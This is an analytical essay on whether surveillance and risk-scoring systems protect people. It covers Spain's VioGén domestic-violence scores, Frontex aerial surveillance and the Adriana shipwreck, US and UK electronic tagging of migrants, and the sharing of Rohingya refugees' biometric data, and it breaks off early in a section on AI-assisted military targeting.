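When VioGén had about 61,000 active cases, AlgorithmWatch described the system's performance figures as reasonable but said VioGén might have systematically underestimated risk. Such figures can show whether women rated at higher risk go on to suffer more attacks, but not whether the patrols prevented any. As in England and Wales, successful protection would also make the predictions look less accurate than they were.

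The fixed cut-offs make it possible to avoid this problem. A woman whose answers put her just above the line between low and medium should get patrols, while a woman just below it gets mainly advice and contact with an officer. Their risks are almost the same, so if the women just above the line suffer fewer attacks over the following months, the extra protection is probably the reason. The ministry should have most of the records needed for this comparison, because every new complaint leads to a new questionnaire.

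The comparison would need care, because officers who want more help for a particular woman may raise her score just enough to cross the threshold. Women in closer contact with the police may also report more of the attacks they suffer, which would make protection look useless or even harmful. The researchers would also have to check that the patrols took place. The measures are compulsory, but when a unit lacks the staff to carry them out, officers must notify their superiors and record the problem under the instruction. Active cases have risen by about three-quarters since January 2020, so such shortages may not be unusual.

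Outsiders have had trouble checking VioGén. From 2018 onwards, Eticas offered the ministry a free and confidential internal audit. Eticas says the ministry welcomed the idea but did nothing. So Eticas worked with the Ana Bella Foundation to reverse-engineer the system from outside, and published the results as *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). The ministry published a book on the method, *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, by González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas. People whose safety depends on the score have reason to want someone other than the operator to repeat its research, even if that research is good.

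Gemma Galdon Clavell, who founded Eticas, told ABC News that the system's engineers never had data on what happened to women after they received a score. If so, the engineers could not have learned from the system's worst failures. The current rules address part of this complaint by requiring a specialist police unit to add a report to VioGén after every killing or attempted killing in a domestic violence case. These reports should help reviewers understand individual deaths, but reviewers would also need to follow the women who survived to find out whether a "low" score is usually right.

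Those women make up most of the caseload. The first assessment goes to the judge and the prosecutor, so a mistakenly low rating may weaken a woman's case for a restraining order if they give it weight. Without an order, she can wait up to 90 days for a routine reassessment, and the police may close her case. AlgorithmWatch reported that some victims' organisations reject the idea of a low score because an abuser may take a report to the police as a challenge. On that view, a woman can be in the most danger while the police are assessing her risk.

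The rating may also change what she does. Police must tell her the level, the main reasons for it and that it can change. A woman who hears "low" might reasonably decide she can stay at home, and if the rating is wrong, she could be worse off than if nobody had scored her. Police would help her more by telling her what share of women with that rating were attacked again.

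## Has border surveillance saved lives at sea?

Frontex, the European Union's border agency, uses planes and drones to watch the Mediterranean and part of the Atlantic. It says the flights help save lives, but when it spots a boat in trouble, it usually has to leave the rescue to someone else. It had spent more than €500 million on aerial surveillance in the Mediterranean region since 2017, according to *Frontex spends half a billion on aerial surveillance* (2024).

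In May 2026 Frontex (2026) announced its 1,000th surveillance mission of the year. By then its planes had flown more than 5,060 hours and contributed to about 7,900 detections. The 1,000th flight took place off Cabo Verde, where Frontex says its cooperation with the government is aimed at "tackling cross-border crime and saving lives at sea". It says aircraft there support rescues by "detecting vessels in distress and relaying coordinates to rescue coordination centres".

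Few detections are rescues. The milestone flight, for example, detected 73 contacts and reported nothing suspicious. Frontex (2026) gives a narrower count in slides prepared for a meeting on search and rescue. In 2025 its aircraft made 851 sightings connected with search and rescue, involving about 38,700 people. This figure counts people the crews saw in possible need of help, some of whom would have survived if no aircraft had come.

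Frontex also uses the flights for border control. Newsday (2026) reported that a senior Frontex official, Mariusz Kawczynski, stood beside a drone on Crete and called it indispensable for seeing "the threats that are coming to our borders". The boats that Frontex watches as a border problem carry the people it says it is helping to save.

### From the aircraft to the boat

The crews stream video to Frontex headquarters in Warsaw, where a surveillance team that includes Frontex staff and search-and-rescue experts from national coast guards works around the clock. They record the boat's course and speed, the state of the sea, how crowded the boat looks, any heat from below deck and whether they can see life jackets. The most detailed public account of what happens next is *Decision on how the European Border and Coast Guard Agency (Frontex) complies*, which the European Ombudsman, the EU's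 complaints watchdog, issued in February 2024.

The team sends its report to the rescue coordination centre responsible for that stretch of sea. In the central Mediterranean the centres belong to Italy, Malta, Tunisia and Libya. Only the responsible centre can declare an emergency and organise a rescue.

The team leader in Warsaw can also order a mayday relay, a radio distress call that every ship nearby can hear. Frontex says it does this if it can verify for itself that lives are in imminent danger and believes the responsible centre is unaware of the emergency or is not coordinating a response. Typical cases are a boat about to sink or people already in the water.

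Whether Frontex sends a sighting report or a mayday relay strongly affects who reaches the boat first. Monroy (2026) explains in *Sea-Watch recovers drowned people in the Mediterranean* that Frontex does not send its sighting reports to humanitarian rescue groups, so their ships depend on the mayday relays. Humanitarian ships try to take the passengers to a European port, while Libyan patrol boats take them back to Libya, where human rights groups have documented widespread abuse of detained migrants.

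People make all the important decisions in this process. An officer in Warsaw judges how much danger the boat is in, and a national official decides whether to launch a rescue. No AI appears in the Ombudsman's account. Software may help the crews pick out boats in radar or camera images, as it does on many patrol aircraft, but none appears in Frontex's 2026 announcements. The case is still relevant to AI because better detection software would mainly speed up finding boats, and most of the dispute is about what happens after they are found.

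### Testing the claim with flight tracks

Human Rights Watch (2022) and Border Forensics, a research group that investigates violence at borders, tried to test whether Frontex's surveillance flights save lives. Frontex does not publish a list of its chartered aircraft, so the researchers identified them by their radio codes and call signs, then bought flight-tracking data for May 2020 to September 2022. An aircraft on patrol flies in long, regular lines, and a sudden loop or sharp turn suggests that the crew has seen something. Border Forensics' *Airborne Complicity* describes the code the researchers wrote to find these manoeuvres automatically.

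The statistical analysis combined flight hours with records of crossings, deaths and interceptions in 2021 and 2022. The records came from two United Nations agencies, the Maltese government, Frontex's incident database and a classified EU report. On days when Frontex aircraft flew for longer, Libyan forces tended to intercept more boats. Border Forensics calls this correlation "moderate" in one place and "moderate-to-strong" in another. The analysis found no correlation between flight hours and the death rate.

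Both results have other possible explanations. In calm weather more boats leave Libya, more aircraft can fly and more patrol boats go out, so flights and interceptions could rise together even if neither affected the other. The result on deaths is even weaker, because some boats disappear without witnesses. Also, if Frontex flies more when it expects dangerous crossings, the extra deaths on those days could hide a real benefit. Comparing ordinary days with days when a mechanical fault grounded the drone would give better evidence.

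The incident records are stronger evidence than the correlation because they link particular sightings to particular interceptions. In 2021, Frontex aircraft made 433 detections in the central Mediterranean, involving 22,696 people. According to Human Rights Watch, Libyan forces took back about 10,000 people that year in operations made possible by Frontex's information, almost a third of everyone they returned from the sea. The records also suggest that the aircraft played very little part in finding the boats whose passengers landed in Italy or Malta.

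On 30 July 2021, for example, a Frontex drone turned sharply and looped at 05:20 GMT, probably over a small wooden boat with about 20 people aboard. It looped again at 08:00 at a spot the boat could have reached by then. A humanitarian ship, the Sea-Watch 3, was sailing north through the area after rescuing 40 people from another boat. It received no alert, and at 12:28 its crew happened to see a Libyan patrol boat chasing the wooden boat inside Malta's search-and-rescue zone. Frontex's database lists five boats detected from the air that day, and Libyan forces intercepted all five.

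The reconstruction has gaps. Human Rights Watch interviewed four men whom Libyan forces had caught that day, but none of them had been on the boats it traced, and the official records do not fully match. The men described beatings by Libyan crews. One said crew members struck him with rifle butts until he lost consciousness.

Frontex could have filled some of these gaps. The researchers made 30 requests for documents. In processing 27 of them, the agency identified thousands of relevant documents but released only 86, many of them heavily redacted. It also refused to let the researchers visit the Warsaw centre or speak to its operational staff.

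Frontex told Human Rights Watch that its surveillance helps save lives and that it must alert all coastal authorities, including Libya's, when it spots a boat in distress. This legal argument is serious because Frontex would deserve much of the blame if it kept a boat's position from the responsible rescue centre and the boat sank.

Frontex's duty to inform Libya does not prevent it from informing everyone else. The main disagreement is over what counts as distress. Human Rights Watch wants Frontex to treat every overcrowded, unseaworthy boat on the open sea as being in danger and to alert all ships nearby. Frontex broadcasts only when it sees an imminent threat to life, and argues that premature mayday calls can cause problems.

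Some of the 10,000 people intercepted might have drowned if no patrol boat had come, and a count of lives saved at sea should include them. But international law forbids returning people to a place where they face torture, and a rescue isn't complete until they reach a place of safety. The researchers have good evidence that surveillance helped Libyan forces catch people, but much less evidence of how many of those people would otherwise have drowned, reached Europe or boarded a humanitarian ship.

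### The Adriana

On 10 June 2023 a fishing boat called the Adriana left Tobruk in Libya for Italy with about 750 people aboard. It sank off Pylos in Greece four days later. Rescuers saved 104 people and recovered 82 bodies, and more than 600 people are presumed to have died.

The timeline in the Ombudsman's decision, given here in UTC, shows that the authorities knew about the boat for most of a day:

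- **13 June, 08:01.** Italy's rescue centre tells its Greek counterpart, with Frontex in copy, that the boat has 750 passengers and that there are reports of dead children.
- **09:47 to 09:57.** A Frontex plane films the boat, sends the footage to Greece and leaves because it is short of fuel.
- **11:00.** The Greek coast guard makes contact with the boat. Its helicopter flies over at 12:35 and 15:00.
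- **16:35.** Frontex asks for an update and offers a drone. Greece does not reply.
- **18:50.** Greece asks Frontex to send the drone to another overcrowded boat, adrift off Crete.
- **21:34 and 21:52.** Frontex offers twice more to send the drone to the Adriana. Greece does not reply.
- **About 23:00.** The Adriana capsizes.
- **14 June, 04:05.** The drone reaches the boat's last known position and finds only the rescue operation.

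The European Ombudsman counts four unanswered communications over the two days, while the Frontex Fundamental Rights Office (2024), an independent unit within the agency, counts three before the sinking. The difference is probably a message that Frontex sent at 02:46 on 14 June, after the boat had sunk, telling Greece that the drone was on its way.

Frontex acted better in this case than its critics might expect. It sent a plane outside the plane's operational area, passed on what the crew saw and repeatedly offered to return. The rules did not allow it to go back without Greek consent or to ignore the request to fly to Crete. That request may have been reasonable, since the boat there did need a rescue, and the drone may have helped the people on it.

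The case also shows that surveillance can do little on its own. The Greek authorities had known since the morning where the Adriana was. They had seen it from a helicopter, and their patrol boat reached it at 19:40, more than three hours before it capsized. The passengers needed someone to decide to rescue them and then take them off the boat safely. Survivors and others have alleged that the coast guard's actions contributed to the sinking.

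A drone overhead might have helped settle that question. The recording equipment on the Greek patrol boat was off, for disputed reasons. Frontex internally recommends that its aircraft stay at emergencies as a "second pair of eyes", and the European Ombudsman thought a Frontex aircraft might have recorded what happened and possibly influenced the coast guard's conduct. There was reason to want a witness, because the EU's anti-fraud office had earlier found that Frontex aircraft were diverted so that they would not witness "pushbacks", in which border forces drive migrants away without hearing their claims.

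Frontex did not issue a mayday relay for the Adriana. Its team saw that the boat was badly overcrowded and saw no life jackets, but judged it seaworthy because it was holding a steady speed and course. Frontex had made a similar judgement four months earlier about a boat near Crotone in Italy. Its plane turned back because of strong winds, the boat broke up, and about 100 people died.

Many overcrowded boats that look as steady as the ones in these two disasters arrive safely, but inquiries tend to examine the boats that sink. If Frontex treated every such boat as an emergency, merchant ships would be sent to many that would have arrived safely without help. These false alarms would take up time and could draw ships away from a worse emergency. But hundreds of people can die when an emergency is missed, which is a good reason to accept a lot of false alarms.

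The European Ombudsman found that Frontex had broken no rules and did not decide whether it should have issued a mayday. Greece already knew about the boat, and nobody can say whether a mayday would have saved lives. But the inquiry found that Frontex had no written guidelines on when to issue a mayday. No fundamental rights monitor was in the Warsaw control room when the plane filmed the boat, even though this happened during normal working hours.

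In the decision, the Ombudsman suggested that Frontex publish guidelines on mayday relays and pay more attention to reports from humanitarian groups. The Ombudsman said Frontex should fly for a country only if that country agrees to keep it informed, answer its offers of help and explain any refusal, and should consider leaving if a country persistently violates people's rights. The Ombudsman also asked the EU's legislators to set up an independent inquiry into deaths in the Mediterranean.

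### More maydays, and more alerts to Libya

Mayday relays have become much more common. Frontex told Human Rights Watch that it had issued 21 in the central Mediterranean between January 2020 and April 2022. In 2025 its aircraft issued 222, about one for every four sightings connected with search and rescue. The 2025 figure covers the whole fleet, so the two are not directly comparable, but the wider area seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. Frontex may have changed its practice after the Adriana. Its crews also dropped life rafts in three emergencies in 2025 and 2026.

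The outcome of each mayday is harder to find out. The Ombudsman found two cases in which the responsible rescue centre apparently launched no rescue after a relay. Chiara Denaro asked Frontex for a list of its relays, with the number of people aboard and the outcome of each case. Denaro reports in *List of Mayday Relay calls issued by Frontex aerial assets* that Frontex replied on 5 March 2024, eight days after the Ombudsman's decision, calling the request "too wide" and asking for search keywords. Denaro answered that "mayday" was a fairly clear keyword and narrowed the request to 2023. Such a list would be one of the best tests of Frontex's claim, since it would show which calls brought a ship in time and where the survivors landed.

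Frontex sent 484 alerts to the Libyan rescue centre in Tripoli in 2025, almost twice as many as the year before. Monroy reports these figures from Frontex's answer to a member of the European Parliament. In 2021, Libyan forces intercepted the people aboard in almost half of the cases Frontex sighted. That share fell to between 16% and 23% in 2022 to 2024, then rose to about a third in 2025.

From January to 10 August 2026, Frontex reported 158 sightings to Libya, and Libyan forces followed up 106 of them, or two-thirds. Monroy also gives the 2026 share as "almost half of all cases", perhaps because that figure includes boats that Frontex reported only to other countries. Both shares are higher than the one for 2025.

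Fayol and Harari (2026), in *Refoulement des migrants vers la Libye*, used leaked records from Operation Irini, an EU naval mission based in Rome. They counted 452 boats, carrying 23,499 people, that Libyan forces reached between 2019 and 2024 after Frontex had detected them first. In at least 54 cases in the records, Libyan forces acted outside their own search-and-rescue zone. The records label all these operations "rescues", including those by militias.

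These totals are probably too low. The records list about 61,000 people picked up by the Libyan coast guard over more than five years, yet Border Forensics counted over 32,000 people returned by Libyan forces in 2021 alone. The leak strengthens the 2022 findings because it comes from a different set of official documents and doesn't depend on interpreting a drone's turns.

Mayday relays can also lack information that rescuers need. Monroy reports that journalists and the rescue group Sea-Watch found several relays in which Frontex had omitted the boat's course and speed. Sea-Watch's crews asked for these details but didn't get them, and Libyan forces reached those boats first. In September 2026 Sea-Watch published a radio recording in which a Frontex drone pilot confirms giving the Libyan coast guard the position of an inflatable boat. A Libyan patrol boat then took the roughly 65 people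 aboard back to Libya.

### Do fewer crossings mean fewer deaths?

Surveillance could also save lives by deterring crossings. If smugglers expect drones to spot their boats and patrol boats to turn them back, fewer people may set out, and fewer may drown. Some European politicians make a related argument against rescue ships, which they say encourage departures.

The figures for 2026 offer little support for the claim that border surveillance saves lives at sea. Frontex reported that irregular crossings into the EU fell by 40% in the first four months of the year. Yet the International Organization for Migration, a UN agency, had recorded 1,000 deaths by April, twice as many as in the same period of 2025, according to Fayol and Harari. By late September, more than 1,970 people had died or gone missing in the Mediterranean, compared with at least 2,185 in all of 2025.

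The journey seems to have become more dangerous. SOS Mediterranee, which operates a rescue ship, reports that arrivals in Italy fell by 56% while roughly one in 35 people attempting the crossing died or disappeared. Because the number of deaths rose, the fall in crossings is not evidence that lives were saved. These figures also don't show that surveillance caused the deaths. Storms, worse boats, longer routes and fewer rescue ships could each have contributed, and even more people might have died without the flights.

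### Ships with drones, and a new mandate

One recent project deals with the gap between seeing a boat and reaching it. From May to July 2026, Frontex and the Italian Coast Guard tested two drones that take off from a patrol ship, the Dattilo. Frontex (2026) reported that the drones flew 150 hours over 19 days at sea and reached up to 150 kilometres from the ship. In a simulated rescue, one drone found a small inflatable boat and helped coordinate the response. One contractor was Shield AI, but the announcement describes no AI function.

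This is a more promising way to save lives than sending a plane alone, because the crew watching the video can go and pick people up. It is also close to what Human Rights Watch urged Frontex and EU governments to do in 2022, which was to put ships wherever they fly aircraft. The evidence so far is a successful trial with a staged emergency. The benefit will depend on how many such ships patrol near the dangerous routes and what orders their captains have.

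On 27 October 2026, the European Commission proposed rewriting Frontex's legal mandate. Frontex would gradually grow to 30,000 officers and take a much bigger role in deportations, including from one non-EU country to another. It could buy "digital and AI-enabled tools" on behalf of member states, and a new centre would monitor public social media posts for developments at the borders. These details come from the Commission's press release, reproduced in Europalov's *(Forslag) Europaparlaments- og rådsforordning (EU) .../... om Den europeiske grense- og kystvakt* (2026).

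The press release says that Frontex plays "a key role in search and rescue operations", but none of the main changes it lists is about rescue. The closest requires member states to report within 24 hours any event that could significantly affect EU borders, but the Adriana sank about 15 hours after the first alert. The list also omits the Ombudsman's proposal that governments should have to answer Frontex's offers of help.

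Critics object mainly to the growth in surveillance and deportation. A coalition writing in EDRi's *EU transforms Frontex into a high-tech deportation command centre* (2026) says Frontex's budget would almost double, to nearly €12 billion for 2028 to 2034. It also warns that Frontex could combine facial images and other personal data from its border surveillance network with face recognition. That is a prediction about how Frontex might use its new powers, and the European Parliament and the member states can still change the proposal.

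They could also use the negotiations to add what the Ombudsman asked for. AI that spots small boats sooner could save people nobody has noticed, such as those on a boat with no working phone. It would also help Libyan patrol boats find more people if there are no new rules on alerts. It would have made no difference to the Adriana, because the Greek authorities already knew where the boat was.

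## Are tracking and biometric registration a kinder way to manage migrants?

Governments that watch migrants at sea also track many of them after they arrive, and often call this humane because the alternative is detention. *Smart Borders or a Humane World?*, by Aizeki, Boyce and colleagues (2021), describes how leading Democrats and some Republicans in the United States promoted "smart" border technology as a kinder option than the first Trump administration's policies. U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) calls its tracking programme Alternatives to Detention, which implies that the roughly 180,000 people in it would otherwise be locked up.

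### How the app and the ankle tag work

A contractor, BI Incorporated, supplies the equipment and many of the caseworkers. ICE officers decide whom to enrol and which kind of monitoring each person gets. GAO's *Alternatives to Detention* (2022), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, describes three main kinds:

- An ankle tag follows the wearer's location by GPS, Wi-Fi and the mobile network, and sends an alert if someone tampers with it.
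- A phone app called SmartLINK checks the person's face at set times.
- An automated system phones once a month and recognises the person's voice.

SmartLINK users have their faces photographed when they enrol. At each check-in they take a selfie, which the software compares with the enrolment photos, and the app records their location. If the faces don't seem to match, ICE says, a BI employee or an ICE officer looks at the pictures before anyone takes action. The agency says the app cannot track people continuously on their own phones. BI also issues phones that could track them continuously, but ICE says it has not turned that function on.

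ICE reports that fewer than 1% of check-ins trigger a face-matching alert. More than 150,000 people were using the app in September 2024, according to the Amica Center, a legal aid group. If each checked in once a week, a 1% alert rate would produce about 1,500 alerts a week. Few people are likely to have someone else pose for their selfie, so most of these alerts are probably false. What happens to the people flagged therefore depends heavily on whoever reviews the alerts.

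When a device stops responding or sends another warning, BI first tries to reach the person. If it can't, ICE officers search. If they also fail, they pass the case to the team that hunts for fugitives. Officers can respond to a missed check-in or another broken rule by moving someone from the app to an ankle tag, though the cause may be innocent, such as a faulty phone. A Honduran woman whose app had malfunctioned told The Markup she was afraid that officers would knock on her door and she would not know what to say (*Meet SmartLINK, the App Tracking Nearly a Quarter Million Immigrants*, 2022).

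ICE's guidance tells officers to start most people on strict monitoring, review each case every 30 days and relax the conditions for those who comply. GAO looked at about 68,000 people who were still waiting for a court decision and whose monitoring technology had changed at least once between 2018 and 2020. Nearly half had waited more than six months for the first change. ICE kept no record of whether officers had done the reviews.

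### Would these people otherwise be in detention?

The programme's rules suggest that most people in it would not otherwise be detained. ICE set it up in 2004 as an alternative to detention, but GAO describes it as a "supplemental requirement" that officers can add to an ordinary release, such as release on bond. Only people already out of custody are eligible. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, has said that an earlier version of the programme was not an effective substitute for detention, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Immigration*.

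ICE's Alternatives to Detention programme grew from about 87,000 people in August 2020 to 118,000 a year later, according to *ICE Now Monitors About 118,000 Immigrants Through Its Alternatives to Detention Program* (2021) by TRAC, a data research centre at Syracuse University. Kocher's *Trump Administration Orders Massive Expansion of GPS Ankle Monitors for Immigrants* puts the peak at about 375,000 near the end of 2022. Enrolment had fallen to 281,613 by March 2023, according to TRAC's *ICE's Detention Numbers Creep Upward* (2023).

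The table below compares later counts with the number of people in detention. It draws on TRAC's *Over 225,000 Immigrants Monitored by ICE's Alternatives to Detention Technology* (2022), a TRAC release that Punjab Outlook reposted, TRAC (2025), TRAC's *ICE Immigration Detention* (2026) and TRAC (2026). The September 2025 detention figure comes from Documented (2025), a New York news site.

| Date | In detention | Monitored |
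|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 19,502 | 227,508 |
| December 2024 | 39,152 | 187,193 |
| September 2025 | about 60,000 | 181,210 |
| February 2026 | 68,289 | 179,991 |
| April 2026 | 60,311 | 180,701 |

In April 2022 ICE was monitoring nearly 12 times as many people as it detained. It had too few beds to detain most of them, so it would have released them anyway. Tracking may have replaced some detention that year, because the Biden administration reportedly asked Congress to cut the number of funded beds from 34,000 to 25,000. However, monitoring had grown by about 110,000 people in the previous eight months. The comparison is rough because several people can pass through one bed in a year, but 9,000 fewer beds could account for only part of that growth.

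Since then, the numbers of people detained and monitored have moved almost independently. Detention rose by about three-quarters between December 2024 and February 2026, while monitoring hardly changed. When detention fell by about 8,000 over the next two months, monitoring rose by only about 700. These totals can hide movement in both directions between detention and monitoring, and ICE's data have contained serious errors. In May 2023, the agency published figures in which the number of people on ankle tags jumped from 4,576 to 188,934 within weeks, a rise that TRAC (2023) called highly implausible. Still, there is no sign in the totals that ICE detains fewer people because it tracks others.

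Most people with open cases are neither detained nor tracked. ICE had about 7.6 million people on its non-detained list in October 2024, according to Documented, and roughly 2% of them were in the tracking programme. The typical person with a tag would probably otherwise have been released without one, which makes the programme an example of net-widening, where a measure extends control to people who would otherwise have faced less of it.

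Monitoring has also become harsher since 2025. On 9 June 2025, ICE told its staff to use ankle tags "whenever possible", as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ICE moves to shackle some 180,000 immigrants with GPS ankle monitors* (2025) reported. The number of people wearing them rose from 20,012 at the start of the second Trump administration to 53,192 in July 2026, according to Kocher's *Over 50,000 People Are on ICE Ankle Monitors* (2026). Total enrollment was flat, so ICE must have moved many of these people from the app to a tag.

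Some of the new wearers had not come from detention. In late July 2026, hundreds of Haitians in Ohio who had been living there under a temporary protection scheme received letters telling them to report to an office in Cincinnati, and many left with a tag. In another case, a tag replaced freedom on bond. An immigration judge had ordered the release of a man known as N.N. on payment of a bond, with no other conditions. ICE did not appeal, but it gave him an appointment after his release and fitted a tag there, according to RFK Human Rights, which is suing ICE over the policy.

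### Attendance, cost and harm

The programme's main practical aim is to make sure people attend their immigration hearings. GAO found that participants attended about 99% of hearings between 2015 and 2020, but BI recorded attendance for only 39% of participants, and ICE officers chose which ones. ICE also did not compare participants with similar people who were not monitored. Anyone who misses a hearing risks being ordered deported in their absence, so people have a strong reason to attend even without a tag. ICE once used attendance as a target but dropped it because the rate was always above 99%, which left no room for improvement.

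Figures on absconding are even more confusing. ICE told Congress that 33% absconded in the 2020 fiscal year, while GAO calculated 9% from the same programme's records. ICE divided the number of absconders by the number of people who left the programme that year, and GAO divided it by the number who took part. Neither figure measures how likely a newly enrolled person is to abscond before their case ends, because ICE's method leaves out people who are still complying and GAO's includes people who enrolled too recently to have had much time to abscond.

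ICE later adopted the wider denominator and reported that 4.3% had absconded and 94.9% had complied in the first five months of the 2023 fiscal year. But the compliant group included people ICE had stopped monitoring. About 90% of participants left the programme for ordinary unmonitored release, most with their cases still open, and GAO found that programme officials generally did not check what happened to them next.

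The case for monitoring is strongest for people who would otherwise be detained. Biometric Update's *Think tank says biometric monitoring of asylum seekers is better for all* reports that the Niskanen Center considers the programme effective and fairly cheap, but wants better privacy protection for participants and for people who appear in the background of video check-ins. Kocher and Trickler-McNulty, in *The Alternatives to Mass Immigrant Detention No One is Talking about*, also prefer alternatives to mass detention. They cite ICE figures showing that over 90% of participants attend their first hearings, and that participation costs about $7 a day, compared with $200 to $300 for detention. They particularly emphasise case management, in which a caseworker helps people understand and follow the process, and which can help people without requiring them to wear a tag.

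Whether tracking saves money, like whether it is kinder, depends on what would otherwise have happened to the person. NPR's *The human and financial costs rack up as immigration detention expands* (2026) puts detention at $125 or more a day and alternatives at usually less than $10. Morrissey's *ICE Is Putting Ankle Monitors on People Who Show Up* (2025) reported that by August 2025, people in the programme had been in it for more than 700 days on average. At $10 a day, 700 days of tracking cost $7,000, while two months of detention at $125 a day cost about $7,500. Tracking may therefore save little when it replaces a short detention, and its full cost is an added expense when it replaces ordinary release.

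The money goes to BI's owner, the private prison company GEO Group. Terpstra (2026), in *The big and growing business of ICE ankle monitors*, found that the switch from the cheap app to ankle tags was bringing significant revenue to GEO Group, the largest private operator of ICE detention centres. The company can earn money from the same person in a cell or on a tag, so it has little reason to care whether tagging replaces detention.

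The tags can also hurt people. In a 2021 survey published by the Cardozo law school, 90% of respondents said an ankle monitor had harmed their physical health, and 20% had received electric shocks, according to The Nation's *ICE Is Subjecting a Record Number of Asylum Seekers to Electronic Monitoring*. People with complaints may have been more willing to answer, so the true rates could be lower. The mothers and other plaintiffs in a class action filed in June 2026 describe bleeding, lost sleep, lost jobs and missed medical care, according to the Amica Center's *Lawsuit Targets New ICE Rule Causing Widespread Harm Through GPS Monitoring* (2026). N.N. has to lie still for 30 to 50 minutes every day while his tag charges. The plaintiffs are asking the court to end blanket tagging and make ICE decide each case individually.

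A tag can also lead back to detention. Evan Benz, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, told Medill on the Hill that ICE had used tags to find people at home, sometimes asking them to come outside because of a supposed fault in the device and then detaining them. Benz gave no figures, so it is unclear how common this is. The same is true of Benjamin's similar warning about tracking people before criminal trials.

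### Britain's tagging pilot

The United Kingdom tested the same idea on a much smaller scale. From 2022 the Home Office, the interior ministry, put GPS ankle tags on up to 600 people who had arrived without permission and were on immigration bail, which let them live outside detention under conditions. It wanted to know whether tags helped it stay in contact with asylum seekers, made them less likely to abscond and worked as an alternative to detention.

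Those were reasonable questions for a pilot. But after the campaign group Privacy International complained, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, found that the Home Office had broken the law. The tags recorded people's movements day and night. Such a record can reveal a person's religion, sexuality or health, for instance through visits to a mosque or a clinic (ICO, 2024).

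The regulator mainly objected that the Home Office could not adequately explain why it needed this much information. The Home Office could not show that it had considered less intrusive methods, and it had not properly assessed the risks to people who might speak little English or have had a traumatic journey. Staff lacked clear guidance on when a tag was necessary and proportionate. The Home Office also did not clearly tell the people wearing the tags what data it collected, how long it would keep the data and who else might see it.

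In March 2024 the regulator ordered the Home Office to correct its policies and privacy information for the data it still held and warned that any further tagging on the same basis would be unlawful. Trendall (2024) reports in *Home Office asylum seeker ankle tag-monitoring pilot 'highly intrusive', watchdog finds* that the Home Office rejected the finding.

The order came late and was fairly mild. The pilot had ended in December 2023, so there were no tags to remove, and officials could still use the location records until someone deleted or anonymised them. The regulator also did not decide whether a better-justified scheme would be lawful, or address whether the tags had reduced absconding. But it was right to place the burden of proof on the government. A government that says tracking is the milder option should have to show that it looked for even milder ones, such as regular phone calls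 or reporting in person.

### The Rohingya registration

Registration can seem much gentler than an electronic tag. Refugees who have lost their papers can use a fingerprint to prove who they are and collect food, and aid agencies can stop one person from claiming another's share. But the same record can end up with the government the refugees fled.

In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and the Bangladeshi government then jointly registered more than 800,000 refugees, collecting fingerprints, photographs and family details. Each refugee received a "smart card" that gave access to aid. According to a Human Rights Watch investigation published in June 2021, Bangladesh passed at least 830,000 names to Myanmar, along with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could decide whom to allow back. Myanmar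 reportedly cleared about 42,000 to return.

Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 of the refugees. All but one said UNHCR staff had told them to register in order to get aid, without mentioning that their data might go to Myanmar. They received a receipt with a box recording their consent to share the data, but the receipt was in English, which few of them could read. Some later learned that Myanmar had cleared them for return and hid in other camps, afraid that Bangladesh would send them back. The investigation did not find that Bangladesh had forced anyone to return because of the lists.

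UNHCR denied wrongdoing. It said staff had explained the purposes of the registration, asked separately for permission to share data with Myanmar, and told refugees that they would get the card whatever they answered. It also argued that the data would help protect refugees' right to go home. That argument has some merit, because Myanmar had long refused to recognise most Rohingya as citizens, and a record linking a family to its village could support a later claim to return.

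Twenty-four interviews cannot show how many of the 800,000 understood what they were agreeing to. But even a correctly worded question is a poor test of people's consent when the person asking it also controls their food. UNHCR could have reduced the pressure on them by registering them for aid first and asking about Myanmar months later, in a separate interview. Those who wanted to return could then have volunteered their details, and the others would not have had to refuse anything.

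### What real substitution would look like

Ghezelbash and Molnar (2025), in *From Surveillance to Empowerment*, call many tracking schemes "alternate forms of detention". They would allow technology only where it helps people in detention, or at risk of it, to live freely in the community. They also want individual decisions, time limits and regular reviews, and suggest check-ins that use a PIN instead of facial recognition.

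Their first condition is easy to test. Before fitting a tag, an officer could record whether the person would otherwise be detained and why, and a judge could check the answer. N.N. would not have met the condition. If many of the tags replaced detention, the number of detainees should also fall as tagging rises, after allowing for changes in arrivals and arrests.

ICE could test whether monitoring improves hearing attendance among people it has already decided to release. It could randomly assign some of them to the app and others to simple reminders of their hearing dates, then follow both groups until their cases end. If attendance is the same, ICE has no good justification for using the app on people it was already going to release.

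Tracking should also end when the reason for it does. In the United States, the average time in the programme rose from 319 days in December 2022 to 606 days two years later, and then to more than 700. Some of the rise is because fewer new people joined, which pushes up the average. But a person who has attended every hearing for two years has given ICE good evidence that the tag is unnecessary.

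A migrant's data remains on file after the tag is removed. ICE requires its contractor BI to keep what it collects, including voiceprints, for the life of the contract, which can continue long after a participant has left the program. Governments could set a deletion date for each record when they collect it. That would not help the Rohingya whose details Myanmar already has, because neither Bangladesh nor UNHCR can make the Myanmar government delete its copy.

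## Does AI targeting spare civilians?

Armed forces use AI to help choose targets, and its supporters often say it will spare civilians. Those civilians cannot opt out, and some of them will die if the claim is wrong.

### The humanitarian case

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that machines could fight more humanely than people. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, anger or revenge, or because they see what they expect to see. Arkin cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians. A robot has no life to protect, so it could hold its fire until the target was clear. It could also combine information from more sensors than a soldier can take in, and record crimes by the soldiers around it. He thinks robots would save lives even if they sometimes broke the laws of war, as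 long as they did so less often than human soldiers, and he has supported a moratorium until they can meet that standard.

Arkin was writing about weapons that would pick and attack targets on their own. In 2018 the United States made a broader argument about humanitarian benefits in a paper submitted to UN talks on such weapons. It cited munitions that disarm themselves, software that makes commanders more aware of nearby civilians, better forecasts of a weapon's effects, and more accurate automated targeting. It also argued that the technology could reduce the need to return fire immediately in self-defence, and urged governments to encourage such innovation instead of banning it.

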